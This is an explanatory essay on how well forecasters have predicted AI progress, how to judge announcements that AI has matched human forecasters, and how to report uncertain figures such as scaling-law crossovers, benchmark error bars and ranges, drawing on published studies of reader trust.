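Benjamin Todd (2026), in *Recent AI progress wasn't overhyped. Almost everyone underestimated it*, scored 18 months of forecasts, including his own, and found that most people had underestimated AI progress. Superforecasters and the public underestimated it the most, AI experts underestimated it less, and company leaders were slightly too optimistic.

Todd's own forecasts underestimated the pace of progress. In August 2025, he forecast that models would score 32% on FrontierMath, a test of very hard mathematics problems, by the end of 2026, and 97% in 2030. They reached 40% by the end of 2025 and 94% by September 2026. He forecast 23% on a competitive programming test by the end of 2026, but models had reached 53% a year before that. He had also given AI a 7% chance of solving a famous unsolved problem by December 2027. In a December 2024 survey of more than 1,000 AI researchers,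 the median date for solving such a problem was about 2054. Todd writes that AI seems to have solved one of the Millennium Prize problems in September 2026, and that it had solved hundreds of other important open problems by October.

Todd gives two reasons for these errors. He placed many forecasts halfway between the old trend and the faster one since 2024, but the faster trend continued. He also misjudged what steady progress looks like on a percentage scale. A rise from 2% to 4% roughly doubles the odds of solving a problem, and so does a rise from 10% to 20%. Someone who sees the first rise and expects another two points will therefore forecast far too low.

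The panel's near-term forecasts also underestimated progress. When the Forecasting Research Institute began its survey on 20 April 2026, the longest 80% horizon METR had measured was 1.5 hours. Experts expected 3.4 hours by the end of the year. On 8 May, before the survey had closed, METR added Claude Mythos Preview at 3 hours 6 minutes. The median expert still expected an 80% horizon of eight hours in 2030, and the median superforecaster in 2028. Even if the horizon doubled only every seven months, it would grow from 3.1 hours to eight by February 2027. Experts might have doubted that the trend would continue, but only a very sharp slowdown would justify 2030.

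Other forecasting records are more accurate. Epoch AI's *How well did forecasters predict 2025 AI progress?* found that the median forecasts for 2025 were mostly close. The median forecast for FrontierMath was 40%, and the outcome was 40.7%. For OSWorld, a test of computer use, the median forecast was 60% and the outcome was 72.6%. The exception was Cybench, a cybersecurity test, where forecasters were 20 points too low. Cotra, who took part in the same exercise, overestimated progress on nearly every benchmark but greatly underestimated AI companies' revenue. Todd and most other forecasters also correctly predicted that AI would not yet have large effects on economic growth or employment.

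The record since early 2025 therefore supports forecasting faster progress on benchmarks, but how much faster is uncertain. The misses are not independent, because one unexpectedly good year for AI raises many test scores at once. They also concern only test performance. Naam argues that forecasts based on time horizons have predicted too much progress when compared with company work records.

The record also does not clearly show whether superforecasters or subject experts are more reliable. In 2022, the Forecasting Research Institute convened 169 forecasters from the two groups to forecast risks including AI, climate change and pandemics. Its *Assessing Near-Term Accuracy in the Existential Risk Persuasion Tournament* scored their answers to 38 questions that had resolved by mid-2025 and found the two groups about equally accurate overall.

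Forecasters' dates also shift with recent news. *A visualization of changing AGI timelines* (2026) tracked named individuals and found that only Todd's forecast moved earlier during 2025, while everyone who changed their forecast between January and April 2026 moved it earlier. A forecaster who expects their next update to be toward an earlier date should make that update now.

### Wide intervals do not mean late dates

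With the same median, a wider distribution puts more probability on early dates as well as on late ones, so uncertainty about a date is not a reason to assume that the event is far off, though people sometimes treat it as one. For example, if two forecasters both use lognormal distributions with a median of ten years until some milestone, but one expects a typical error of a factor of two and the other a factor of four, the second gives a higher probability that the milestone will arrive within five years.

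| Typical error | Chance within 3 years | Chance of taking over 30 years |
|---|---|---|
| Factor of 2 | 4% | 6% |
| Factor of 4 | 19% | 21% |

The less certain forecaster has almost five times as much reason to prepare for the next three years. Greater uncertainty also gives more reason to prepare early in the 160-hour horizon example, because replacing the 12-hour estimate with the full interval added dates up to 219 days earlier, as well as dates up to 105 days later.

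The expert panel's figures imply a 20% chance (25% of 80%) of reaching its broad milestone by 2039. Someone who reads the survey as "2050" and plans for nothing earlier ignores that chance. Doubts about a forecasting method are a reason to move the estimated date toward what other evidence suggests, which may be earlier or later.

### Updating on an announcement of parity

When a company or research group announces that AI has matched human performance, a forecaster should compare how likely the announcement would be if AI had met the milestone with how likely it would be if AI had not. The forecaster then multiplies their earlier odds by the ratio of the first probability to the second. In the invented examples below, the forecaster starts with a probability of 30%.

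| Origin of the announcement | Chance of it if met | Chance of it if not met | New probability |
|---|---|---|---|
| One test, with its rules fixed in advance | 80% | 5% | 87% |
| Ten independent tests, with any success published | nearly 100% | 40% | 52% |
| Announcement of an easier milestone | 95% | 75% | 35% |

Each of the ten tests in the second row has the same 5% chance of a false success as the single test in the first. Readers see only the success, so they need to ask how many attempts there were. News outlets that repeat an announcement add no evidence.

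In July 2026, the Forecasting Research Institute published *AI models have likely reached parity with superforecasters on ForecastBench*. ForecastBench scores the probabilities that forecasters assign to future events. Some questions come from standard data series such as share prices, and others from prediction markets and forecasting platforms. The institute reported that several AI systems were "statistically indistinguishable" from superforecasters, and that a system from the company Cassi AI was the first to rank above them on market questions.

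The statistical wording shares a problem with other parity claims, because failing to find a difference does not show equality. The one-sided p-value for Cassi AI's system was 0.41, which corresponds to a gap of about a quarter of a standard error. The p-values for the xAI and Google DeepMind systems were 0.14 to 0.16, which correspond to gaps of about one standard error. Cassi AI's result is the strongest evidence of parity among the three, but the institute did not say how small a gap between two forecasters would count as equality.

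*The Copier Line* (Dominus, 2026) counted 527 forecasters on ForecastBench by August. If 500 forecasters were all as good as the market price they saw, about 25 would appear significantly better at the 5% level by luck. After correcting for the number of tests, Dominus found that none beat the price, although Cassi AI's system and the superforecasters' median came close.

The match to the milestone is also imperfect. The human forecasts date from 2024, and the institute extrapolated to compare them with newer systems, a method it says becomes less reliable over time. Good Judgment's *Not So Fast* (2026) objects that those superforecasters worked largely alone and rarely updated their answers, whereas teams that discuss and update do better. Good Judgment has an interest in the result because it sells superforecasters' services, but that does not weaken the objection. Good Judgment also points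 out that an earlier model's forecasts had a correlation of 0.994 with the market prices it was shown, and a system can score well by copying a good price without any forecasting skill.

Forecasters also had reasons for caution before July. *AI forecasting in 2026* (2026) describes earlier claims of parity that relied on questions whose answers were already known and could have leaked to the models. It also reports that professionals were still clearly ahead of AI in the second quarter of 2025 in live competitions run by the forecasting platform Metaculus.

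Better evidence came in September. The Straits Times' *Start-ups are betting on AI to predict the future* reports that AI systems took the top two places in the Metaculus Cup, a contest between people and machines. The human entrants forecast the same events at the same time, so the objection about a frozen baseline does not apply. These placings could still involve luck, but they came from a different set of questions and support the July claim. By November, Astral Codex Ten treated AI as equal to or better than top human forecasters on traditional questions.

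*How well can large language models predict the future?*, by Bastani, Kučinskas and Karger, cites two earlier predictions of how long AI would take to match top forecasters. Nate Silver predicted 10 to 15 years, and Tyler Cowen predicted one or two, which was right for traditional questions.

A milestone that covers all forecasting would need more evidence than the Metaculus result. About a year earlier, the Forecasting Research Institute had found that AI did significantly worse on conditional questions, such as how an election result would affect the chance of a stock market crash. Experts who spoke to Astral Codex Ten in November thought that AI was still behind top superforecasters on such questions. If a forecast's written criteria include them, the Metaculus result should raise the forecast's probability only modestly.

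## How to state an uncertain figure: reporting rules and experiments on readers

### Let the uncertainty set the digits

Metrology, the science of measurement, has a standard guide to stating uncertain results, *Evaluation of measurement data* (2008), from JCGM, a joint committee of international measurement and standards organizations. The guide advises laboratories to quote an uncertainty to at most two significant digits in most cases and to round the estimate to match. *Good Laboratory Practice for Rounding Expanded Uncertainties and Calibration Values* (2019), from NIST, the US national standards institute, gives worked examples. A value of 1.3578 mg with an uncertainty of 0.5775 mg becomes 1.36 ± 0.58 mg, and 285.41 mg with an uncertainty of 102.98 mg becomes 290 ± 100 mg.

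By this rule, METR's estimate of 11 hours 59 minutes for Claude Opus 4.6, with an interval from 5 to 66 hours, should be reported no more precisely than 12 hours. The minutes are useful only in a table comparing several analyses of the same data.

Rounding should be the last step in a calculation. NIST warns against rounding intermediate values, and JCGM allows extra digits where someone will calculate further with the figure. This matters for crossing points because they depend on small differences between coefficients. Rounding a single coefficient in Liew and Kato's law left the implied crossover uncertain by more than four orders of magnitude. Researchers should round the crossing but publish the coefficients in full.

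JCGM also discourages using ± for a single standard error, because many readers take it for a high-confidence interval. An author checklist reproduced in *Learning the Error Patterns of Language Models* (2026) advises against symmetric error bars on skewed results, because the bars can extend to impossible values such as a negative error rate. Most intervals for crossovers are lopsided, so it is better to print both ends than to use ±. The checklist also says authors should state which kind of variation the bars capture, such as different random starts or test questions.

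### A digits rule for crossovers

On a log scale, the ratio between the upper and lower ends of an interval can determine how many digits to report. If the ratio is at least ten, the interval contains a power of ten. If it is at least two, the interval contains a number with one significant digit, such as 3 × 10^22. An author can therefore round to a power of ten in the first case, or to one significant digit in the second, and still print a figure inside the interval.

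| Interval for the crossover | What to print |
|---|---|
| Spans less than a factor of 2 | two digits and the range |
| Spans a factor of 2 to 10 | one digit and the range |
| Spans a decade or more | a power of ten and the range |
| Has no upper limit | the lower limit only |

Rounding further than this can put the figure outside its own range. For example, an interval from 2 × 10^22 to 8 × 10^22 FLOP contains neither 10^22 nor 10^23. Rounding to the nearest power of ten should use the log scale, where the midpoint between 10^22 and 10^23 is 3.2 × 10^22. If the interval is very lopsided, the nearest round figure may still fall outside it, and the author should then keep another digit.

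When the crossover point has no upper limit, the data are compatible with no crossover at all. The author should then leave out a central estimate, because it would suggest a location that the data do not support.

If the crossover lies outside the data, the author should also state how many times larger it is than the largest run. An interval calculated from the fitted curves can't show whether those curves continue beyond the data, and readers can use the factor to judge how heavily the result depends on that. Xiao's failed prediction, for example, was for at least 100 times the computation of the largest fitted run.

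### Checklists for scaling laws and human baselines

*(Mis)Fitting* (Li, Kudugunta and Zettlemoyer, 2025) reviewed 51 papers on scaling and found that many left out details needed to reproduce their results.

| Detail reported | Papers out of 51 |
|---|---|
| Training setup | 40 |
| Definitions of the variables | 36 |
| How the models were evaluated | 29 |
| How the curve was fitted | 28 |
| Analysis code | 19 |
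| Scores or saved models | 17 |

Their checklist follows the order of the work. Authors should give the formula and its assumptions, then the number and sizes of the models, the amount of data, and how they counted parameters and computation. They should explain how they chose settings such as the learning rate and whether these changed with scale. For the fit, they should report the algorithm, its starting values, any runs they dropped, and how they checked the result.

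Li and colleagues also refitted scaling laws to existing and new training runs, changing one choice at a time. For budgets above 10^22 FLOP, the fitted best ratio of tokens to parameters was below 18 when they kept only models trained at ratios of 18 or less, and above 22 when they kept only those trained at 22 or more. A reader who doesn't know which ratios the researchers tested can't tell whether the estimate reflects the models or the design of the experiment.

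The survey found no consensus on how far a scaling law can be extrapolated, and most of the papers reported no meaningful check of their law. *From Approximation to Emergence* recommends examining the residuals, the gaps between the measured losses and the fitted curve. If the curve is too low at both ends of the range and too high in the middle, the formula is wrong and more runs won't fix it. A plot of residuals takes little space and would let readers judge whether the formula fits.

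Wei and colleagues' checklist for human baselines, which they used in their review, also guides the design, running and reporting of new studies. The chemical and biological standard *STREAM (ChemBio)* has two further requirements that would help with claims of parity. Authors should justify any difference in how they summarize human and model scores, such as using the best person but the average model run. If they have no human baseline, they should explain why and describe what they used instead, such as expert judgement.

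Developers may not follow a checklist even when one exists. *What do model reports say about their ChemBio benchmark evaluations?* (2025) compared three leading developers' reports from spring 2025 with the STREAM criteria and found noticeable differences. Completing a checklist also doesn't make a result accurate. Li and colleagues do not prescribe a single method because no known set of choices guarantees a good fit.

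### Error bars on test scores

In *Adding Error Bars to Evals*, Miller (2024) treats the questions in a test as a random sample from a much larger set of possible questions. He recommends printing the number of questions and putting the standard error in brackets under each score. When two models answer the same questions, he also recommends printing the difference between their scores, with a standard error and confidence interval calculated from the differences on each question.

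In an invented example from the paper, one model beats another by 2.5 points on a mathematics test but loses by 3.1 points on a programming test and by 2.7 on a multilingual one. Only the win is hard to explain by chance, because its interval runs from 1.2 to 3.8 points, while the intervals for both losses include zero. Without the intervals, the model would seem to be the weaker one because it lost two of the three tests.

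The standard error needs a correction when test questions are related. If a reading test has many questions about each passage, a model that misunderstands one passage may get several answers wrong. In data from the reading test DROP, correcting for this roughly tripled the standard error, from 0.44 to 1.34. The same correction is necessary when a few people each supply many answers.

Miller also gives a formula for planning a test. Under the assumptions in his example, a test needs about 970 independent questions to have an 80% chance of detecting a 3-point difference between two models. Asking each question several times helps when a model's answers vary. With 198 questions, taking ten answers to each instead of one lowers the smallest difference the test can reliably detect from 13.2 points to 7.5.

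Bowyer, Aitchison and Ivanova (2025), in *Don't Use the CLT in LLM Evals With Fewer Than a Few Hundred Datapoints*, object to using Miller's method on small tests. Under the central limit theorem (CLT), an average is approximately normally distributed when the sample is large. In their simulations with 100 questions, the usual 95% intervals contained the true score only 92.5% of the time. They recommend the Wilson interval, which is designed for proportions, or a Bayesian interval.

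| Correct answers | Usual 95% interval | Wilson interval |
|---|---|---|
| 20 of 20 | 100% to 100% | 84% to 100% |
| 19 of 20 | 85% to 105% | 76% to 99% |
| 172 of 200 | 81.2% to 90.8% | 80.5% to 90.1% |

The usual method fails badly with 20 questions, where it can give a perfect score no uncertainty. With 200 questions, it and the Bayesian method differ by less than a point. The simulations somewhat favoured the Bayesian method, because they drew true scores from the same distribution that the method assumes. When Bowyer and colleagues changed that distribution, the Bayesian intervals generally did no worse than the usual ones.

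Miller's formulas assume many questions, and Bowyer and colleagues accept them for tests with thousands, so the dispute is mainly about smaller tests. The Wilson interval is just as easy to calculate and works for both small and large tests, so there is little reason not to use it for a single score. For a claim of parity based on a few hundred questions, though, the choice of people or test setup usually matters far more than the choice of formula.

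### When an average hides the pattern

A model can have the best average score and still lose on most of the tasks behind it. Oh (2026), in *State-of-the-Art Claims Require State-of-the-Art Evidence*, checked pairs of top models on ten leaderboards for three properties that readers might expect of a superior model:

- Its average lead is more than 0.2 times the standard deviation of the lead across tasks.
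- It wins on more than 60% of the tasks.
- Reversing the ranking would require removing more than 20% of the tasks.

In just over half of the comparisons, the model with the better average failed at least one check. That share ranged from 39% on MMLU, a test of academic knowledge, to 75% on a set of time-series forecasting tasks. Using more of the MMLU subjects did not reduce it.

A lead can fail a check without being due to chance. A model might be reliably much better at mathematics and slightly worse at everything else. The words "state of the art" imply a broader superiority than the average can show, so Oh suggests writing "ranks first on this benchmark" instead and reporting the share of tasks won.

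The same advice applies to comparisons with people. On SuperGLUE, the leading systems beat the human baseline on six of the ten tests. Even if a single system had beaten the baseline on all six, its share would be exactly 60%, which fails the second check.

### Three claims rewritten

The claims and data below are invented. Each rewrite states the task, the people or methods compared, the conditions and the interval, then lists what the interval leaves out.

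**"Method B overtakes method A at 3.72 × 10^22 FLOP."** Suppose the evidence is the earlier experiment, with eight runs per method over three decades centred on 3.72 × 10^20 FLOP, so that the largest run used 1.2 × 10^22 FLOP. With the scatter estimated from the same runs, Fieller's method puts the crossing between 19 and 4,500 times the central computation, or between 7 × 10^21 and 2 × 10^24 FLOP. This interval spans more than two decades, so the estimate should be rounded to the nearest power of ten on a log scale, which is 10^23. No people took part, so a description of the two methods replaces the description of a human group.

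> When we train language models on English web text and tune the settings at every size, method B's fitted loss falls below method A's at around 10^23 FLOP (95% interval 7 × 10^21 to 2 × 10^24). Before rounding, the estimate is 3 times the computation of our largest run, and the upper limit is 140 times. The interval covers random variation between runs, but not other datasets. We assume that both trends continue unchanged.

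If the researchers had run the same number of experiments over only a tenfold range of compute, the interval would have no upper limit. They should then write that method B overtakes method A, if at all, above 2 × 10^21 FLOP, about twice the compute of their largest run.

**"The model has reached human level."** If the evidence for this claim is the earlier 200-question example with five people of varying ability, the writer has to replace "human" with a description of those people and "level" with the measured difference between their scores and the model's. A test of equivalence checks whether the 90% interval for that difference fits within a chosen margin. Here the interval runs from about 9 points below people to 5 above, so it doesn't fit within a margin of 5 points.

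> On 200 questions about British tax law, the model scored 86%. Five qualified accountants, working alone with reference books and without AI, each answered 40 of the questions and averaged 88%. The model scored 2 points lower (95% interval 10 points lower to 6 higher), so we can't show that it performs within 5 points of such accountants. The interval includes uncertainty from the choice of questions and accountants, but not from errors in the official answers, the effect of other prompts, or any difference between these questions and an accountant's work.

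The rewrite is much less impressive than the original, but a tax firm could use it. The firm can compare its own staff with the five accountants and decide whether a 10-point shortfall would be acceptable.

A forecast such as "AI will match experts in March 2028" can be more precise than its data allow. Suppose the best model scores 65% on a test in December 2026, experts average 80%, and the best score has been rising by 12 points a year. At that rate, the 15-point gap closes in 15 months, in March 2028. But if the gap has a standard error of 3 points and the yearly gain has an independent standard error of 2 points, Fieller's method gives a range of 8 to 25 months. That runs from about September 2027 to January 2029, which is too wide to identify a month and barely narrow enough to identify a year.

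> The best model scored 65% on our patent-law test in December 2026. Twenty patent lawyers with at least ten years' experience, given four hours and no AI, averaged 80%. If scores keep rising by about 12 points a year, a model will reach the lawyers' average around 2028 (95% interval September 2027 to January 2029). The interval covers errors in the scores and in the rate of progress, but not a change in the trend. An S-shaped curve that levels off at 78% fits the past scores about as well, and if scores follow that curve, no model will reach the lawyers' average. We will count the average as reached when an independent tester reports a score of at least 80% on this version of the test.

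### Do ranges lower trust?

Researchers and officials sometimes leave out uncertainty because they fear that stating it will make them look incompetent. Van der Bles, van der Linden and colleagues tested this in four online experiments with 4,249 people and a field experiment with 1,531 people on the BBC News website (*The effects of communicating uncertainty on public trust in facts and numbers*, 2020).

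In the first experiment, 1,122 people read a short text about unemployment in the UK, tigers in India or global warming. One group saw only an estimate, such as 1,484,000 unemployed people. Another also saw a range, in this case 1,413,000 to 1,555,000. A third saw a sentence saying that the figure was uncertain and could be somewhat higher or lower. The table shows the average ratings.

| Version of the text | How uncertain the number seemed | Trust in the number | Trust in the writers |
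|---|---|---|---|
| Estimate only | 4.14 | 4.52 | 4.55 |
| With a range | 4.78 | 4.31 | 4.58 |
| With a sentence about uncertainty | 5.82 | 3.51 | 4.19 |

The sentence lowered trust in the number by 1.01 points, or 0.75 standard deviations. The range lowered it by 0.21 points, which was not statistically significant (95% interval from a fall of 0.43 to a rise of 0.01). Any real loss of trust from the range was probably less than half a point.

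In a larger study, *The effects of communicating uncertainty around statistics, on public trust*, Kerr, van der Bles and colleagues (2023) surveyed 10,519 people in 12 countries during the first months of the COVID-19 pandemic. Participants read that about 17% of infected people in their seventies needed hospital care, and some also saw a range from 10% to 34%. The range may have slightly lowered trust in the number, but it did not affect trust in the people who produced it. A further experiment with 2,309 people in the UK found similarly small effects for projections of deaths, which are more like AI forecasts than the hospital figure is.

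The two papers share three authors, so the second is not a fully independent replication. Other studies have found less favourable results. Kerr and colleagues cite one in which a range for future COVID-19 deaths lowered people's general trust in scientists. *Communicating uncertainty about facts, numbers and science* reviews earlier research in which between 25% and 49% of participants saw ranges as a sign of honesty and competence, while between 8% and 20% saw them as a sign of dishonesty and incompetence. In small focus groups about breast cancer screening, a confidence interval confused women with less education and lowered their trust in the information.

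It is appropriate for readers to trust an uncertain number somewhat less than a certain one. Whether they understand how uncertain it is matters more, and the evidence on this is less encouraging. In their second experiment, van der Bles and colleagues halved or doubled the width of the range and changed the wording of the sentence to match. The size of the uncertainty had no statistically significant effect on how uncertain the number seemed to participants, who may not have known whether the range was wide or narrow for an unemployment figure.

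This suggests that authors should explain the width in words, for instance by saying that the upper limit is 230 times the lower one. Kerr and colleagues describe earlier research in which words such as "around" and "estimated" did not change readers' trust in a number. Writing "around 10^23 FLOP" without a range is therefore unlikely to convey much uncertainty, and a vague warning that the figure is uncertain could lower trust without telling readers anything useful.

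These experiments don't show how an engineer or a minister would react to a crossover with a 230-fold range. The ranges they tested were much narrower. The unemployment range extended only 5% either side of the estimate, and the hospital range spanned a factor of 3.4. Participants also rated their trust but did not have to make any decisions.

### When a single figure serves better

One argument for reporting a single figure is that people have to make a single decision. A developer has to choose one method for a training run, and a government has to set one date for a new rule. Readers may also ignore a range or quote whichever end suits them. For example, a company could advertise a time horizon of "up to 66 hours" while a critic of the same model cites 5 hours. Each side of the dispute over Anthropic's acceleration could likewise quote the end of the interval that supports its view.

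People making a decision need one number, but it is often not the central estimate. In the patent-law forecast, a law firm that considers late preparation four times as bad as early preparation should be ready by the date when the chance of a crossing reaches 20%, as with Anthropic's warning line. Treating the interval as a probability distribution puts that date in December 2027, three months before the central estimate of March 2028. The firm couldn't calculate the earlier date from the central estimate alone.

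A single rounded figure works well when any value in the range would lead to nearly the same result. This is often true of the best amount of training data. The Llama 3 re-analysis showed that even a large error in the token count may waste only a small share of the computing budget, so a developer can plan with the central estimate.

A range is necessary when the best choice depends on where in the range the true value lies. If the crossover could be anywhere between 7 × 10^21 and 2 × 10^24 FLOP, someone planning a run of 10^23 FLOP doesn't know which method will do better. The most useful response may be to do a larger test run, but they wouldn't see the need for one from a single figure. When a dispute is about whether something has passed a fixed threshold, such as whether progress has doubled, the author can add the probability that it has. That makes it harder to quote one end of the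 range as if it were the finding.

Headlines and summary tables have room for only one figure, but the author can still round it, put the range in the same sentence or the next column, and keep the unrounded figure in the published data. If the interval has no upper limit, the headline should give the lower limit, since any other single figure would be a guess.
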